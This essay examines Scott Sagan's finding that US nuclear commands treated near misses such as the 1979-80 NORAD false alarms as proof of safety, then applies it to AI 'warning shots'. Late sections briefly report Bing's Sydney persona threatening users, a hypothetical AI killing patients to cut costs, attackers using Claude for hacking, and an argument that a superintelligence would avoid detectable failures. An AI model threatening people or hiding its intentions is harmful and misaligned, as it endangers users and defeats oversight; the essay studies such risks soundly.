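# Scott Sagan on near misses taken as proof of safety, and what the finding implies for AI

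## What did Sagan find about the way US nuclear commands read their near misses?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces during the Cold War. A near miss is an event that could have led to a disaster but did not. Sagan found a number of them in formerly classified archives. He argued that the commands involved tended to take them as evidence that their safeguards worked, and so learned less than they could have. A safeguard here means anything designed to stop a first failure from becoming a disaster, such as a device, a rule or a person checking a screen. Writers on AI risk have since used Sagan's argument.

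Sagan began from the fact that no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident or without authorization. In his book, he asks whether the military had done something very intelligent to avoid accidents or had merely been very lucky. Kelly (2012) reprints the passage in *Operation Falling Leaves*, a blog post on the Cuban missile crisis.

### Two theories of accidents

Two schools of thought about organizations give different answers. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who founded normal accident theory, argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their managers do. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, and there is so little slack that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra warnings and safeguards may not help, because they add to the complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

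High reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied organizations that run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, and concluded that good design and management explain the record. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Portuguese teaching slides on Sagan's first chapter, lists the conditions they consider important. Leaders put safety first. The organization has redundant safeguards or information channels, so that one can fail without disaster. People close to the work can make decisions, and constant training gives them a shared culture of reliability. The organization also learns by trial and error, using simulation where real errors would be too dangerous.

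The theories disagree on that last condition when it is applied to near misses. If the high reliability theorists are right, a near miss lets the command find a problem and fix it without suffering an accident, which makes it safer. Normal accident theorists expect the command to miss the lesson or learn the wrong one. The causes of a near miss are usually ambiguous, so leaders can choose the explanation that suits them. People deny responsibility to avoid blame. Operators who expect punishment leave out or misreport some of what they saw, which makes the official history inaccurate. Secrecy makes these problems worse, because a unit cannot learn from an incident it never hears about.

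Sagan saw a problem with using near misses to decide between the two schools, which the slides call a catch-22. Something stopped every near miss from becoming an accident, so a high reliability theorist can count each one a historian finds as a success. He therefore searched the records for evidence on points where the theories made different predictions. He also chose a hard case for the pessimists. Political leaders cared intensely about preventing an accidental nuclear war, and the people handling the weapons were disciplined, closely trained and cut off from civilian life. If the problems Perrow described turned up even there, they would probably turn up elsewhere.

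### The radar warning of 28 October 1962

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its missile-warning radars all faced north. The Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars toward the island, in an operation code-named Falling Leaves. The radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, was the most capable. The ones at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama, were there to check its readings.

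The first scare came on 26 October, when a Titan II missile on a test flight from Florida appeared on the Moorestown radar screens. Nobody had told the operators to expect it, and they needed a few tense minutes to see that it was heading southeast, away from the country. The Air Defense Command immediately sent a colonel to the launch base to explain the problem, and from then on the radar sites received advance notice of launches.

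The fix dealt with missile tests, but the trouble on the morning of 28 October had a different source. Moorestown reported to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, that a nuclear strike would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, a simulation tape had been playing just as a satellite appeared on the instruments. The alarm ended at least in part because 9:02 passed without an explosion. The backup radars could do little because Laredo became operational only that night and Thomasville was out of service for more than 16 percent of the emergency.

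The official after-action reports recorded no serious false warnings and even recommended setting up the same radar system again in any future superpower crisis. Sagan at first took these reports as support for the high reliability theorists. Then he read the log books, checked them against unit histories and interviewed people who had been on duty, and he counted at least three false warnings during the crisis. In this case the command left a near miss out of the account that later planners would use, which was worse than misreading it.

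### The Thule bomber crash of January 1968

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 bomber with four hydrogen bombs aboard caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The fire had started in the cabin, where seat cushions lay too close to a heating vent. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The Pentagon told the public that the bombs had been unarmed and that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

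Sagan gave the crash all of chapter 4 (pages 156 to 203), mainly because of the bomber's mission. Thule housed a radar that would be among the first to detect a Soviet missile attack. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, kept an aircraft circling nearby so that, if the base went silent, the crew could report whether an attack or a breakdown was to blame. The bomber, a redundant channel of information, clearly illustrates Perrow's point about redundancy because it also carried nuclear weapons close to the radar it was meant to check on. If it had crashed on the base, or if one of its bombs had detonated, headquarters would have lost the radar and the bomber together, which is roughly what the start of a Soviet attack would have looked like.

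The day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing by the Union of Concerned Scientists. That removed one class of accident, and it is evidence against any version of Sagan's thesis in which nobody learned anything. But it did not address the danger that interested him most, that the warning arrangements themselves would produce a false sign of attack. In one respect it made false warnings matter more. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, later explained to President Carter that bombers waiting on the ground have to go to a higher state of alert at any indication of a missile attack, however unlikely it may look in retrospect.

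### The NORAD false warning of 9 November 1979

At about three in the morning, William Odom, a military aide, called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom called again and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from waking the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. It appears in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

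Software simulating a Soviet attack for a test of NORAD's computers had somehow fed into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon caught the error within a minute by comparing the display with data coming straight from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. Within six minutes, an emergency conference had judged the warning false.

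Brown's explanation to Carter is in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), which the government declassified in 2013, twenty years after Sagan's book. It fits Sagan's finding closely. Brown called the event a "freak incident" and wrote that "the systems worked as designed." He found "considerable reassurance" in what had happened about the reliability of the warning system and human control over the nuclear forces. When Brzezinski passed the memorandum on, he told Carter that in Brown's view the system "has been vindicated." Brown admitted several errors, said that the incident caused him real concern and listed work still to do. But he treated the errors as things to repair and took the outcome as proof that the system as a whole was sound.

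As a fix, NORAD forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence, even though nobody knew exactly what had gone wrong. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. He nevertheless assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would now prevent a repetition.

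Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. The documents point to an older decision. NORAD officers had seen the risk of running tests on the live computer and had asked for a separate machine, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds (Sagan, p. 239). GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system in September 1979, two months before the false warning, after failing to act effectively on earlier recommendations. The false warning was the second time that simulated attack data had been mistaken for real data, seventeen years after the tape at Moorestown.

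Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that he detected a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me" (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). He was writing during an argument over how to answer the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who had complained about the incident. The US reply called Brezhnev's message inaccurate and unacceptable. During that dispute, the government had little reason to publicize doubts about its own warning system.

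### The false warnings of June 1980

The new rule did not prevent the next failure, which had a different cause. NORAD's computers constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

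The first false reading, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and NORAD opened a technical investigation. On 3 June the SAC display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, two hundred. Within about two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. The duty officers again saw that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Still, the episode lasted 33 minutes, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already judged the data false.

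On 5 June Carter read a fact sheet on the incident, which Brzezinski (1980) then forwarded to the Pentagon. The fact sheet called the corrections made since November extensive and said that command center personnel had "performed well." By then NORAD had changed its software to catch any repeat of the error. On 6 June the error came back, the software failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

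Defense Secretary Brown's next report, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), fits Sagan's account least well of these documents, because Brown took the near misses as a sign of danger, at least where the computers were concerned. He told Carter on 7 June that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system," and he considered the situation very serious. He wanted to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with as little publicity as possible.

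Brown (1980) was still confident in the people six days later, when he suggested to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* how to answer questions about the affair. He proposed saying that the automated parts of the system might produce misleading indications from time to time, but that the Defense Department had built in human safeguards and was confident they would "catch all false alerts no matter how they are generated." There was "no chance," he wrote, of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. He was drafting lines for public use, which may explain some of the certainty. Still, three or four catches in a row cannot show that people will catch every false alert. They had done so well largely because the satellites and radars were plainly detecting nothing, during months when nobody in Washington was expecting a war. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objected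 that the same false alert might have gone worse during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

Two senators investigated that summer. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly," since the human part had corrected the electronic part. Their list of repairs is long and mostly sensible:

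- NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.
- It added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which until then its own staff could not see.
- SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.
- The separate test facility, unaffordable before November 1979, began operating in September 1980.

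So the commands could learn quickly once they had a specific fault to work on. Other facts in the senators' report are harder to reconcile with their verdict. NORAD's spokesmen thought the computers and communications equipment generated false data two or three times a year, but before June 1980 nobody kept records of it, so the commands could not study these near misses. Four Air Force commands were responsible for the warning system. Hart and Goldwater found this disturbing, though they saw no evidence that it had contributed to the June incidents.

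*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from the declassified papers, asks why it took so long to call off an alarm that every command post believed to be false, a question none of the official reports took up. On 6 June, when the fault was already known, SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other command posts had closed the matter. The senators worried more about the opposite error, that stray data might confuse the operators during a real attack, and Brown shared the worry. A warning system has to avoid both errors, but measures against one can make the other more likely. Normal accident theorists expect this kind of conflict between goals.

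GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed the system's shortcomings to poor management and inadequate computers. In 1985, GAO reported that NORAD had addressed the faults behind earlier false warnings, but that false warnings were still occurring.

### The finding, and whose words "the system worked" are

Sagan found that the US nuclear commands usually repaired the part that had failed, then took the fact that the failure had gone no further as evidence that the rest of the system was sound. They therefore had little reason to ask why such failures kept arising. He covers the incidents of 1979 and 1980 in the last part of chapter 5, on pages 225 to 249. According to the Archive's summary of those pages, defense officials were reluctant to admit organizational failings. They blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, and persuaded themselves that the system was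 "foolproof." Sagan discusses the false warnings of the Cuban crisis in chapter 3, around pages 126 to 133, and his conclusions are in chapter 6, from page 250.

People often sum up this attitude as "the system worked," but Sagan uses those words in earnest in one of the passages that Kelly reprints. He writes that the good news about the Titan missile of 26 October 1962 is that "the system worked even without redundancy," because Moorestown could tell a friendly missile from a hostile one on its own. He also praises how quickly the Air Defense Command learned from the incident. As a description of official complacency, the phrase is a paraphrase, though a fair one, because Brown and the two senators came close to saying it. None of the three belonged to the commands, however. Brown was the civilian head of the Pentagon, and Hart and Goldwater sat on the committee that oversaw it. For 1979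 and 1980, the clearest statements of the attitude come from the people who were supposed to check the commands' work, which if anything makes the problem look wider than Sagan's thesis requires.

The four cases do not support the finding equally. The November 1979 case fits it best. The 1962 warning is really a case of faulty reporting, and Thule led to a bigger change than we would expect from the theory. The evidence from June 1980 is mixed because Brown's private alarm and his public assurance came six days apart.

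Sagan attributed these problems to the structure of the work rather than to incompetence. Safeguards interact, goals conflict, and careers suffer when an incident becomes a scandal, and more capable officers would have faced the same pressures. He conceded that the commands had done better than one should have expected, given how complicated their systems were and how little time a warning left them.

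## When is a near miss evidence of safety, and when of danger?

In every near miss, something went wrong, which suggests that the system is more dangerous than people hoped, and something stopped it, which suggests that a safeguard works. After the false warning of November 1979, Harold Brown gave more weight to the evidence that the safeguard worked. Whether that was a mistake depends on the probabilities involved.

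### A worked example

Suppose an official thinks her warning system is equally likely to be robust or fragile. An initiating event is the first failure in a chain that would end in disaster if nothing stopped it. For simplicity, neither kind of system has more than one a year. In a robust system, the chance of an initiating event in any year is 0.05, and the safeguards stop it with probability 0.999. In a fragile system, the chance is 0.5, and the safeguards stop it with probability 0.9.

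At the end of the year she learns only that there was no disaster. The robust system avoids disaster for a year with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.99995, and the fragile one with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the system is robust should now be 0.99995 / (0.99995 + 0.95), or about 51 percent. Her belief barely changes because even the fragile system avoids disaster in nineteen years out of twenty.

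Then she reads in the log that there was one initiating event, which the safeguards stopped. The probability of this was 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.04995 in the robust system and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the fragile one, so her belief that the system is robust should fall to about 10 percent. The successful stop favors the robust system by only 0.999 to 0.9, while the initiating event favors the fragile one by ten to one. If the log had shown no initiating event, her belief would have risen to about 66 percent. An official who records only that there was no disaster cannot tell a quiet year from a near miss.

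The reassuring reading is sometimes right. Suppose both systems have initiating events equally often, perhaps because the trouble comes from outside, like storms. Then an initiating event says nothing about which system she has, and only the stops matter. After 20 stops in a row, her belief in the robust system should be about 89 percent, since 0.999 to the twentieth power is 0.98 and 0.9 to the twentieth power is 0.12. But this depends heavily on how bad the alternative is:

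| Stops in a row | Belief in the robust system if the weaker one stops 90% of events | If the weaker one stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | 51% |
| 20 | 89% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99% | 71% |

A fairly short run of successes can show that a safeguard is not poor, but it takes a far longer run to tell a good safeguard from an excellent one. With nuclear weapons, a safeguard that fails once in a hundred times is not good enough.

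The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the safeguard, rather than luck, prevented the accident. Real systems often break these assumptions. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup O-ring behind each primary one, but when the primary ring failed, it led the backup to fail too, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. NORAD changed its equipment and rules between the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, so the later catches tested a somewhat different system. In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons, so even twenty escapes of that kind would not show that the safeguards work.

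In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman makes the same point about nuclear war with a coin. He treats each year since 1955 as a toss in which tails means no war, and counts sixty-six tails in a row. That record alone makes it hard to estimate the chance of heads, so Hellman suggests also looking at how the coin landed. In 1962 it teetered on its edge before falling, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war that autumn at between one in three and even.

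Hellman's engineering example is the Concorde, which had no fatalities until one crashed in July 2000. A tire burst on runway debris, and the pieces ruptured a fuel tank, causing a fire that brought the aircraft down. Concorde tires had already been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Hellman thinks a proper analysis might have grounded the fleet. But he picked the Concorde after it had crashed, and plenty of machines presumably have an unreliable part that never kills anyone. His best evidence is the comparison with ordinary airliners, which somebody could have made before the crash.

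### How people judge decisions that ended in near misses

Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, foam debris regularly struck shuttles during launch, and each safe return seems to have made NASA's engineers and managers less worried about it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether this is a general habit. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss where chance had prevented the failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. According to the journal's summary in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought the near-miss manager more deserving of a promotion than one who had made the same decisions and failed.

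Since the decisions were the same, a fair judge would have rated the managers alike. The ratings show that people treat near misses like successes, but not whether they were too kind to the lucky manager or too hard on the unlucky one. In the second set of studies, which is more useful here, people who had information about near misses chose a riskier option than people without it, and felt that the risk was lower.

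Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this was sensible updating of the kind in the worked example, but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculated that the feeling comes from association, while the estimate comes from following rules. If so, the participants were acting on a feeling that their own estimates did not support, more than reasoning badly from the near miss.

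Later work found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk after "resilient" near misses, which they saw as disasters that did not occur. "Vulnerable" near misses, which they saw as disasters that almost happened, counteracted this effect. The scenarios included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. In AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman adds that the two terms describe ways of seeing an event more than kinds of event. Brown's memorandum of November 1979 gives a resilient description of an event that Marshal Shulman, at the State Department, saw as vulnerable.

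People also differ in which description comes naturally to them. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, shortened from 21 items after a trial with 298 people recruited online. Scores predicted how respondents would react to a near-miss disaster scenario. An organization's verdict on an incident might therefore depend on whom it sends to investigate.

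The basic effect has also appeared in other settings. In 2011 Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found it for floods and hurricanes, and Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and the general public showed it. But the same small group of researchers ran all three sets of experiments, so the later results are not independent replications. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley also studied real airlines, in work that Georgetown University publicized. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

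This research changes Sagan's explanation a little. He attributed the reassuring reading of near misses to the structure of the work, especially to blame and careers. The participants in these experiments had no careers at stake and leaned the same way. In 2023, Tinsley accepted that poor leadership is sometimes at fault but thought more basic psychological factors also contribute. But a volunteer reading a short scenario is in a very different position from a military command with investigators and months to think. The experiments make Sagan's finding less surprising, but they can't show how much of it came from psychology and how much from the organization.

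### Can the nuclear cases decide between the two theories?

Leveson and colleagues, who treat safety as an engineering problem, admire Sagan's collection of near misses but doubt that it settles his question, because either school can explain the cases, one by luck and the other by good defenses. They found no systematic way to resolve the debate. They also note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, though Perrow put nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies, and that oil refineries, which he rated as much less accident-prone, have many accidents.

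The objection is right about outcomes, and Sagan had noticed this catch-22 himself. But much of his evidence concerns what the commands did after near misses. A researcher can check whether an alarm recorded in a log book also appears in the after-action report without knowing whether luck or good design ended it. The objection is therefore stronger against Perrow's claim that serious accidents are inevitable than against Sagan's claim that organizations learn poorly from near misses.

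Karlene Roberts, one of the founders of the high reliability school, proposed identifying reliable organizations by how many times they could have failed catastrophically and did not. An organization qualifies if the answer is in the tens of thousands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that almost any hazardous organization would pass, because one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over the same operating time. By that standard aircraft carriers, a favorite example of the school, do rather badly, because accidents in carrier landings are relatively common. They add that the organizations the school studied understood their technology almost completely, so their success is weak evidence about systems whose operators are still learning how they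 work.

Todd La Porte, another founder of the school, objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had turned the school's observations into a rival theory of accidents. He said his group had described how a few unusually safe organizations worked, without promising that anyone who copied them would be safe. Sagan's reply the same year, *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, put more weight on power and conflicting interests inside organizations. If the school never claimed that good management is enough for safety, Sagan's cases can't refute it, but nobody can cite the school's work to show that a particular near miss was under control either.

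### What the absence of disaster is worth

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about the whole nuclear record. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), Buck Shlegeris describes two camps among people who work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One camp concludes from all the near misses and recklessness that people can't be trusted with very dangerous technology. The other sees a sign of competence in the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 or set one off by accident. Shlegeris, who leans toward the first camp, says its members tend to put the risk from AI at 40 to 80 percent, while members of the second tend to put it at 1 to 10 percent.

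Shlegeris presents the dispute as a conversation about bets. His opponent distrusts dramatic stories and prefers questions people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons would be fired in the next fifty years. Shlegeris admits he would have lost that bet, but he thinks he would have won most bets on whether people would behave recklessly, for instance by building a doomsday machine. He might have given the peaceful outcome a 30 percent chance, but he suspects the optimists would have given only 5 percent to many of the reckless acts that also happened, which is a worse error. One commenter replied that Shlegeris would have lost some of those bets too, since governments signed arms control treaties and several countries gave up their weapons.

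In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, largely sided with the opponent. In his view, the lack of really bad failures implies that some filter makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. He said that if COVID turned out to have come from a biosecurity failure, he would conclude that the filter was much weaker than he had thought. He applied the argument mainly to accidents, which nearly everyone wants to prevent, and less to wars.

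Shah also asked how much evidence the pessimists need. As an illustration, he started from a 0.1 percent chance that a given technology would directly cause human extinction by accident. Raising that to his own figure for AI, about 10 percent, means multiplying the odds by roughly a hundred. Reaching 50 percent takes a factor of about a thousand, and 90 percent about ten thousand. He thought a few alarming stories could not justify the extra factor of about ten or a hundred beyond his own estimate.

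Some commenters raised survivorship bias, since anyone alive to check the record will find no disaster that killed everyone. Shah answered that a disaster killing a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of observers, and that no man-made disaster of that scale has happened.

In the worked example's terms, Shlegeris is counting initiating events and Shah is counting stops. Shah is right that a long record without a nuclear war is some evidence of safety. If the chance of war had been 5 percent every year, Hellman's sixty-six years without one would have had a probability of about 3 percent. At 1 percent a year, roughly Hellman's own estimate, the probability is slightly over half. So the record is good evidence against a 5 percent annual risk but hardly any against a 1 percent risk, which would still make a nuclear war more likely than not within a lifetime. Someone who can't say what the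 unknown filter is also can't check whether it is still there, or whether a new technology has one.

### The engineers who did learn

American warheads became safer partly because near misses did not reassure everyone. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, made the improvements. Eric Schlosser tells much of their story in *Command and Control* (2013).

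Nuclear weapons designers at first took comfort from near misses. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, a single switch prevented one of them from exploding at full force. Stan Spray, a Sandia engineer, remembered that designers at the time seemed satisfied that the safety devices had worked. But switches of that type had moved by accident in about thirty other incidents, which made the Goldsboro accident look much more frightening.

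The Thule crash of January 1968 helped change this. That year the government set a new standard that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident must be no more than one in a million. Sandia set up a safety department under Bill Stevens, who now saw accident reports that secrecy had kept from most designers. Twenty-three weapons had been directly exposed to fire without detonating. Stevens did not find this reassuring, and the table above suggests why. That record makes a one-in-ten chance of detonation unlikely, but it is little evidence that the chance is below one in a hundred, let alone one in a million.

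So Stevens and Spray stopped counting escapes and studied how the weapons failed. Spray's team burned and crushed components and found, among other things, that a charred circuit board could begin to conduct electricity. By 1972 Sandia had designs that dealt with the problem by isolating the detonators from stray power, requiring a unique signal to arm the weapon, and including parts that would fail safely before the isolation broke down.

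New weapons got these devices fairly quickly, but old ones took much longer. The first bombs that had them entered service in 1976. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, and Robert Peurifoy, the head of weapon development, formally recommended refitting or retiring the old weapons. The Pentagon responded with a series of studies. Some of Sandia's own managers objected that a refit would imply the laboratory's earlier work was imperfect, and for a time the armed services stopped telling Peurifoy about accidents. By 1990 the engineers had briefed about 5,000 people.

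Complacency was only part of the reason for the resistance. Refits were expensive, and in the 1960s a faulty safety mechanism had left the Navy with almost no confidence that one type of submarine warhead would work. The Air Force could also truthfully say that it had improved its fire precautions and that serious accidents had become much rarer.

The deadlock broke partly by chance. In 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, heard Peurifoy's briefing and took the matter to the energy secretary. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the last of the older weapons off alert, sixteen years after Fowler's letter and twenty-two years after the standard those weapons failed to meet. The engineers had learned from the accidents, but they did not control the weapons. In December 1990 a review that Drell led for Congress expressed concern that serious problems known for at least a decade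 had gone unattended.

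## How do writers on AI risk use the finding when they discuss warning shots?

Few writers on AI risk cite Sagan for what he found about near misses. They usually cite him to support a broader point about accidents. Writers who argue that people will take comfort from AI near misses mostly rely on other authors. Writers on AI risk usually use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that might persuade people of a larger danger.

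### Who cites Sagan, and for what

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas comes closest to using the finding. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), he cites Sagan on the nuclear forces' near misses, on how a small error could spread through tightly linked satellites, bombers and command posts, and on the conflict between safety and performance. He also makes a point much like Sagan's without citing him for it. Maas writes that AI systems are so opaque that operators may not know what a near miss would look like, and "we may not get many warning shots." He expects developers to learn too little even from the incidents they notice, because engineers working to a deadline have a reason to leave out small anomalies, and companies may hide incidents from each other for fear of revealing how their systems work.

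Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, cite Sagan on how political pressure and bureaucratic interests shape what organizations do, but they take their argument about near misses mainly from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), credits Sagan with applying the two theories of accidents to nuclear command and control. He complains that research on military accidents has advanced little since, and looks instead at how armed forces buy and develop software.

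The defense analyst Paul Scharre draws on Perrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). According to one reader's published notes, his later book *Army of None* uses Sagan to argue that the practices of highly reliable organizations can only delay accidents. The 2016 report also contains a case that Sagan might have chosen, in which, as at NORAD, the fix for one failure did not prevent the next. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing the crew. The equipment meant to identify the aircraft as friendly had performed poorly in many training exercises, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Commanders then kept the Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. Nine days later, a battery detected a missile that did not exist. The operator brought the system to ready, unaware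 or forgetting that it would then fire on its own, and it destroyed a US Navy jet.

Writers who recommend studying AI near misses tend to look to organizations with good safety records. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, draws on the high reliability school, whose model organizations circulate descriptions of near misses widely, hoping that someone with the right expertise will see them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals for reporting AI near misses that borrow from nuclear power and aviation, and calls the literature containing them quite optimistic. That optimism comes partly from the precedents people choose. The military commands Sagan studied also had near misses to study, but often learned little from them.

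### Gwern on warning shots

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the argument closest to Sagan's finding, though he does not mention Sagan. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, a 2024 comment now on his website, Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Nothing bad happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so people can disagree about whether an event was a warning or a minor bug that is easy to patch. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising only to believe in the risk once something convinces them of it.

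In Gwern's Cold War example, someone lists the near misses, and a skeptic replies that the danger was overblown because every one ended without a nuclear strike. The skeptic would take a real warning shot seriously, but never specifies what would count as one.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found the threats funny and spread memes about them, while Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, treated them as a bug to patch. Gwern expects most early misbehavior by AI systems to look like this, amateurish and even adorable, like a small child who threatens to kill you. Adults can laugh at the child because almost all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has similar reason to be confident about AI. The patches also did not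 remove the problem. Transcripts of Sydney's conversations ended up on the web and probably in the training data of later models, and by 2024 people could elicit a similar persona from Meta's Llama 3.1.

Sydney is weaker evidence of safety than the false warning of November 1979, when a safeguard at NORAD at least worked. Sydney didn't carry out its threats because it lacked the means, and that protection disappears as models become more capable.

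Gwern's argument about definitions is less convincing. An event may be good evidence for one side even when people dispute what it means, as the logged initiating event was in the worked example. People can also say in advance what would change their minds. And many writers count events that do serious harm as warning shots, and those events are harder to dismiss.

### Would people recognize a warning?

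Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, has often heard allies say they just have to hope for warning shots. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she replies that people will see an event as a warning only if they already understand the danger. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power outage, another blames a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are arguing about whether the patients should have been on life support.

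Her example of a warning that worked is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough linguistics and computer science to have firm views about what computers could not do. When ChatGPT held a conversation, she changed her mind about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and soon afterwards she changed careers. Other people who saw the same chatbot did not take it as a warning and used it for help with their homework.

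Elmore is probably right that most people need some preparation, but Sagan's cases suggest that preparation is not enough. Harold Brown knew better than almost anyone what a false missile warning could lead to, yet he still found considerable reassurance in the false alarm of November 1979. He was also responsible for the system, so he had an interest in seeing it as safe, and Elmore's account leaves out that kind of interest.

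Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, are also doubtful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any survivable disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to quickly build a better one to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have recognized the trick.

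Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking campaign, and argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for cyber defense. Anthropic may well be right, but its argument makes a warning about AI a reason to build more of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a warning shot could be useful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in government had the plan ready. Their view is close to Elmore's, though it depends more on a few prepared officials than on an educated public.

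### The case for learning from small failures

One reply to Elmore is that accidents are useful mainly to engineers. Everyone already wants safe aircraft, and crash investigators find out how real aircraft fail, in detail that nobody could work out from theory alone. Small AI failures could reveal the same kind of detail about AI systems. They may even be easier to study, because engineers can often rerun the same model under similar conditions thousands of times.

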